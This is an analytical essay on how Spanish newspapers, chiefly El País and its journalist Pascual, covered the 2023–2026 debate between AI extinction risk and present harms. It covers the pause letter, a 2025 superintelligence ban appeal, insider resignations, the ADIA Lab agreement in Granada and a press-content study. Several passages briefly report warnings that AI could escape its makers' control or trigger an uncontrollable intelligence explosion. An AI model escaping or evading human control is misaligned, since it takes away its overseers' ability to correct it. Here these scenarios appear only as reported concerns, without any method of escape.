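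Longtermism may explain why the institute cares about extinction, but a reader can reject the simulated trillions and still object to the deaths of everyone now alive. Gebru's comments to Pérez Colomé have a similar weakness. They mainly concern the billionaires who fund AI companies and the record of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and barely address whether the danger is real. It is harder to dismiss her question about where these people were when researchers faced a backlash for exposing actual damage. Émile Torres, who studies theories of human annihilation, argued more generally that talk of a mysterious future mind draws attention to AI and away from AI companies, which are then free to do as they like.

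Several signatories rejected the choice. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of AI, said that his goal was "the exact opposite of trying to rule out short-term harm", and that a few opaque companies controlled the technology with too little oversight, a criticism Torres would probably share. Helena Matute, a psychologist at Deusto University in Bilbao, wanted agreements covering all the risks and did not understand why some people felt entitled to decide which ones others could regulate. Like Hinton's answer to PBS, neither response addresses the problem that legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space.

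### The missing pause and the letters of 2025

No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as compliance with the letter, and the company kept developing GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the largest version was better than GPT-4 on most tests. Any effect the letter had was on the public debate.

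The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, went further in its 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute dates the statement to 22 September 2025 and counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter has. Spanish commentary followed in late October. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, named Wozniak, Richard Branson and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among the signatories, and compared the idea to banning rain in Galicia.

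The ban at least has a condition for ending it, while the pause had only a minimum length. But "broad scientific consensus" is not easy to measure either, and the rivalry that led Hinton to call a six-month halt naive would be a bigger obstacle to an indefinite one.

A separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, also appeared in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. Banning particular acts avoids the argument over how powerful a system is, though someone still has to detect those acts. None of the articles known to be Pascual's covers either 2025 appeal, but this is weak evidence that he didn't write about them, because he publishes so often.

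Other writers were far less guarded than the people who drafted the 22-word statement. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticizes *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing both as treating humanity's destruction or obsolescence within a decade as almost certain.

### Extinction in the news again

The argument returned to the front pages in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on the 8th and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. *The risks of AI, according to those who have seen it* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), published in El País, reported that Anthropic's staff used "crunch time" to mean the one or two years they thought remained before it became clear whether AI would slip out of their control. Before Coxon, at least a dozen people had issued public warnings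 when they left OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Llaneras (2026), in *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, also in El País, compared this with other estimates:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
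| Survey of 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 data | half answered 10% or more | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Hinton | 10% or 20% | Not specified |
| Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | Not specified |
| LeCun | less than the risk from an asteroid | Not specified |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.6% | Extinction, or nearly, before 2100 |

The gap between the survey and Metaculus is partly due to wording, since people could permanently lose control without dying out, but it is too wide for wording to explain all of it. Llaneras thought the exact figure mattered less than it seemed, because anyone who accepts that AI is powerful should expect it to carry risks. That is enough to justify precautions, but the size of the risk still matters when choosing between better audits and a ban.

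On 15 September, the day after Fernández de Lis's article, Pascual reported the opposing view of experts who see no scientific evidence that AI could cause extinction. They think the industry uses the fear to hide damage to users' mental health, the pollution from data centres, and autonomous weapons that already kill people. Gebru and Torres had made a similar argument about the industry to Pérez Colomé three years earlier. The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt a figure such as 10 per cent, which rests on judgement, but a weaker reason to reject precautions, because they have to be taken before an extinction happens.

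The companies' position had changed more than their critics'. In 2023 their leaders signed the extinction warning but not the letter calling for a pause. By 14 September 2026, Radiocable's *Claves y recomendaciones para sobrevivir en el debate apocalíptico sobre la IA* (2026) was introducing a programme about company heads who said the risk was real and wanted development paused. A week later, SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) covered a briefing with three Spanish specialists, where one question was whether financial interests lay behind the calls to slow down. Such interests might play a part, since a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. But critics had also blamed commercial interest when the same companies would not pause, and because it explains both positions equally well, it is not much help in judging either.

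By late November the argument had moved on to AI that helps build its own successors. In *¿Hay riesgo de que la superinteligencia escape al control humano?*, Fernández (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio were among the experts who warned that automating this work could set off an intelligence explosion that people would struggle to control.

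## Present harms and the balance between the two camps

On 21 March 2023, the day before the pause letter's date, the Spanish government signed an agreement in Granada with ADIA Lab, a research institute from Abu Dhabi. Three members of the government's AI Advisory Council resigned over the agreement, and Pascual reported their resignations a week after the signing.

### Abu Dhabi's money

ADIA Lab (2023) announced that it would put its European headquarters in Granada and start five research programmes with Spanish universities under a renewable four-year agreement. The programmes would cover public health, the economics of climate change, the digital economy, high-performance computing and "interpretable AI" (methods for explaining how an algorithm reached its result). Critics of opaque systems had been asking for research on interpretable AI. The partner was the problem, because ADIA Lab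 is funded by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a state fund that invests the emirate's oil money, and Amnesty International accuses the government of the United Arab Emirates of arbitrarily detaining its opponents.

Carles Sierra, who directs the AI institute of Spain's national research council, was one of the three who left. In AlgorithmWatch's *Abu Dhabi petrodollars land in European AI but opacity sparks criticism*, he said he left because he would not accept joint research with a fund directly controlled by a government "known for its lack of respect for human rights", and because he and the other council members had learned of the agreement from the press. AlgorithmWatch also quoted Kristian Ulrichsen, a Middle East researcher at Rice University, who said the Emirati authorities use AI to try to predict crime and dissent.

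Carme Artigas, the secretary of state who signed for Spain, replied that diplomacy, activism and science were separate, and that Spanish scientists would be free to follow ethical principles in their research. This is a reasonable answer about the work in Granada, but it doesn't cover what Abu Dhabi might do with the results. AlgorithmWatch, however, offered no evidence that any of the five programmes would help the Emirati police. Artigas also didn't address Sierra's second complaint, since the government could have consulted its advisory council on the ethical use of AI whoever the partner was.

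The resignations did not stop the agreement. In April 2024 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública reported in *La sede europea de ADIA Lab en Granada avanza en sus compromisos* (2024) that all five programmes were running, though the headquarters had only a possible site, a former hospital. The ministry stressed that ADIA Lab had received no Spanish public money, but the government was supporting the Spanish researchers who worked with it. The plans for that summer included a school on trustworthy and ethical AI. By June the government was consulting an International AI Advisory Council under Manuel Castells. The council's agenda included privacy, the labour market, threats to liberal democracy and AI's technical risks, according to La Moncloa's *Meeting of the International Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024).

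### Testing AI like a medicine

In April 2023 Pascual interviewed Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO official who wants technology to pass tests before it is sold, as medicines do. According to the summary on CILAC, Ramos had promoted an international declaration on the ethics of algorithms and thought the only question left was how to regulate AI.

Sierra had also compared AI with medicines about two weeks earlier, in an Efe news agency interview carried by El Mercurio de Antofagasta. He said that regulators take years to approve a drug, after three phases of clinical trials, and that a further phase monitors it once it is on sale, while AI companies were releasing a new version to everybody at once roughly every month. By 2026 Hinton also wanted companies to prove their models safe before release, so the idea appeals to people in both camps.

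Testing AI systems before release, as medicines are tested before sale, suits some dangers better than others. Rules on medicines take full effect at the point of sale, while the pause letter was about training, which happens before there is a product to sell. A test before release comes early enough to catch discrimination or false output, if the testers know what to look for. It may come too late for a system that escapes its makers' control during development.

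CILAC is linked to UNESCO, so its editors had an obvious reason to repost the Ramos interview. They may have passed over a lot that Pascual wrote about chatbots that month.

### Carles Sierra in both camps

Sierra, whose resignation seems to put him firmly among those who worry about present harms, also signed the pause letter, as El Mercurio de Antofagasta reported on 5 April. He told Efe that this was not catastrophism, and none of the reasons he gave involved extinction. He said companies had invested a great deal, wanted to make money from it and were being careless as they competed for the largest share. He feared a kind of arms race between them. He also said these systems are built to produce text that sounds plausible, whether or not it is true, and worried about a teenager having a tool that can generate disinformation.

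Another signatory in the same article, the physicist Pablo Jarillo-Herrero of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was mainly worried about disinformation. He compared the pause with an earlier proposal for a moratorium on CRISPR gene editing. He thought AI was harder to contain than nuclear weapons because anyone with a few computers can use it. That is true of using AI, but the letter was about training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which took a very large computing centre.

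Sierra is therefore hard to classify if the coverage is sorted by speaker, because he signed the letter, which suggests one camp, for reasons that suggest the other. Quoting him on the letter could support either camp. Sorting by statement is safer, but his complaint about competition between companies would still be hard to place, since Hinton feared the same race for a different reason.

Sierra told Efe that he opposed prohibition and favoured regulation, a position that fits a six-month pause better than a permanent ban. He wanted a worldwide code of conduct and was discussing how to achieve it with Stuart Russell, one of the letter's promoters. He later became one of the four editors of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (Alonso Betanzos, Peña et al., 2026), a volume on engineering responsible AI.

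### Adela Cortina on fear and enthusiasm

In October 2024 Pascual asked Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Valencia, whether ideology had taken over the debate about AI. She described two main positions. Some people fear AI as the source of all evils, while transhumanists and posthumanists expect it to produce a perfectly happy world. Her division differs from the one between existential risk and present harms, and the more alarmed members of both those camps would belong to her first group.

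Cortina aimed most of her criticism at the enthusiasts and mentioned the fearful in only one clause, without a name or an example. Her example of an enthusiast was Ray Kurzweil of Google, who she said had promised an end to death by 2048. She described this promise as ideology, by which she meant a distorted view of reality that people maintain in pursuit of some goal. She thought it dangerous because it draws on the authority of science.

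Her concerns were closer to present harms. She did not trust companies seeking economic power, or countries seeking geopolitical power, to use AI well. She worried that many people have no access to AI tools, which increases inequality. She also worried that online platforms hold people's attention to collect data, which makes them less able to direct their own lives. She saw education as the main solution. ELLIS Alicante's May 2023 article had also ended with a call for education, on the grounds that an ignorant society is the easiest to manipulate.

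Cortina told Pascual that algorithms should never replace teachers, judges or doctors. An algorithm gives a result, but a person has to be responsible for the decision. She acknowledged that people like convenience and may just adopt the result. Something similar happened in the VioGén case, where a judge had the final word but relied on the program's rating. She also liked the idea of building values into vehicles and care robots so that they could decide without a human nearby. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision to a person, and Pascual did not ask her how she would reconcile the two.

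Pascual also did not challenge Cortina's claim that AI equal to human intelligence would need a biological body because, she said, meaning and intention depend on one. Hinton would disagree, and even if she is right about meaning, a machine may be dangerous without it. Cortina also described existing AI as specialised systems that do certain tasks very well. That description is out of date, now that a general model can design an experiment for Hinton, run it and report the results.

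### Who speaks and who replies

Complaints about balance in the news are hard to check, but it helps to ask who speaks, at what length, whether the same article includes a reply to each claim, and whose account shapes the headline. The answers show how a journalist handled a dispute, not who was right. Equal word counts would be a poor aim if one side had much better evidence.

Two of Pascual's articles, both interviews, are available in full outside El País. The table compares them with two other El País articles, both about the extinction statement. For the interviews, the last column refers to the article's opening.

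| Article | Who speaks | Length | Reply in the same article | Headline or opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascual's interview with Hinton, May 2023 | Hinton | Fourteen questions, mostly on machine intelligence and control; a few sentences on present harms | LeCun's disagreement, without his reasons | Hinton's fear for civilisation |
| El País on the extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Signatories, Altman, Hinton | Entirely on the warnings | None | The signatories' warning |
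| Pérez Colomé on the statement, June 2023 | Signatories and four doubters | Substantial room for both | Yes | A question about the signatories' motives |
| Pascual's interview with Cortina, October 2024 | Cortina | Seven questions, one of them on whether AI can be more than a tool | None from either group she criticised | Cortina's view of science and ethics |

Two interviews are far too few to establish a ratio between the camps. An interview also has one guest by design, so any challenge to the guest's views has to come from the interviewer. On this small evidence, Pascual was tougher on Hinton, who feared extinction, than on the philosopher Cortina, who feared for autonomy. His questions to Cortina mostly invited her to explain her book.

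A newspaper can also balance its coverage over several days. El País published Nuria Oliver's attack on the pause letter four days before the Hinton interview. In September 2026 it printed an article about insiders' warnings one day and Pascual's report on the sceptics the next. The title of Pascual's report, *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?*, includes both views, though "theatrics" is the sceptics' word. This approach works for subscribers who read the paper daily, but someone who finds a single article through a search engine gets only half of the argument.

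Other Spanish newspapers were also giving sceptics the headline by then. On the same day as Pascual's report, elDiario.es published del Castillo's (2026) interview, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, with a headline carrying Canton's assurance that AI is not going to kill us all. Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, thinks the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. That risk does not fit neatly into either camp, because misuse can range from a fraudulent email to a biological weapon.

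### A month of the Spanish press

González-Arias and López-García (2024) studied the debate on a much larger scale in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*. They collected 912 articles mentioning AI, published between 23 April and 23 May 2023, from six newspapers with a print tradition and six that began online. Of these, 36 came from El País and 159 from ABC.

The researchers ran the articles through Atlas.ti, a text-analysis program, using an automatic coding feature from OpenAI that attached 12,405 labels to 9,408 passages. They kept the 67 labels that contained some form of the word "ethics", which gave them 327 quotations. After they checked and divided these by hand, they had 344, including 15 from El País. They then sorted the quotations into 14 themes and recorded who was speaking.

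The destruction of humanity and the need for ethical standards shared first place, with 11.5 per cent each. Malicious use followed with 10.1 per cent. Three groups accounted for about three quarters of the voices:

| Group | Share of all voices | Share of the group's own statements that concerned the destruction of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and scientists | 33.3% | 6.4% |
| The newspaper or the article's author | 22.3% | 10.1% |
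| Technology company representatives | 20.3% | 25.7% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that company representatives supplied almost half of the quotations on destruction, while outside experts talked most about the human habit of treating machines as people. Civil society had 1.5 per cent of the voices, and artists had more than three times as many. These figures are useful to anyone who suspects that the industry promotes talk of extinction, but they do not establish a motive, and they rest on perhaps 20 company statements in a month when Sam Altman testified before the US Senate. González-Arias and López-García do not say whether they counted Hinton, who left Google that month, as an expert or a company representative, and a few of his quotations could shift the result noticeably.

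The tie for first place depends on how the researchers drew their categories. They split present harms among several themes. Malicious use, the responsibility of technology companies, the use of data and sustainability add up to 28 per cent, well ahead of "destruction of humanity", though not everything under those headings was harm that had already happened. "Destruction of humanity" is also a loose category. Its three sample quotations concern possible Chinese spies in scientific laboratories, the military value of language models, and digital intelligence that might be better than the brain. The third is Hinton's answer to Pascual, and none mentions the end of humanity. The researchers put the argument over the pause, and part of the fear of losing control, under a different theme, technological determinism.

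The same problem affects Sierra. His objection to the Emirati agreement, from an interview in El Confidencial, is sensibly placed under democratic governance, but the table of themes does not show that he also signed the pause letter.

The way quotations were selected could also exclude relevant passages. A passage about a woman whom the police failed to protect would drop out if the program labelled it "policing" or "gender violence" without mentioning ethics, and so would a passage on extinction labelled "future risks". The researchers checked that the quotations they kept were about ethics, and acknowledge that they may have missed others. La Vanguardia and El Confidencial together supplied 41 per cent of the quotations, so the totals reflect those two newspapers far more than El País.

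The traditional newspapers gave 15.3 per cent of their quotations to destruction, against 7.6 per cent for those that began online. The figure for the traditional group is very weak evidence about El País, which contributed only 15 of the group's 167 quotations, while La Vanguardia contributed 70.

González-Arias and López-García call their choice of month arbitrary. The month began after the pause letter had been in the news for weeks and ended a week before the extinction statement. It included Hinton's resignation. Going by CILAC's dates, it also included Pascual's interview about losing control of AI, but missed his article on the Spanish advisers and, by one day, his article on Ramos.
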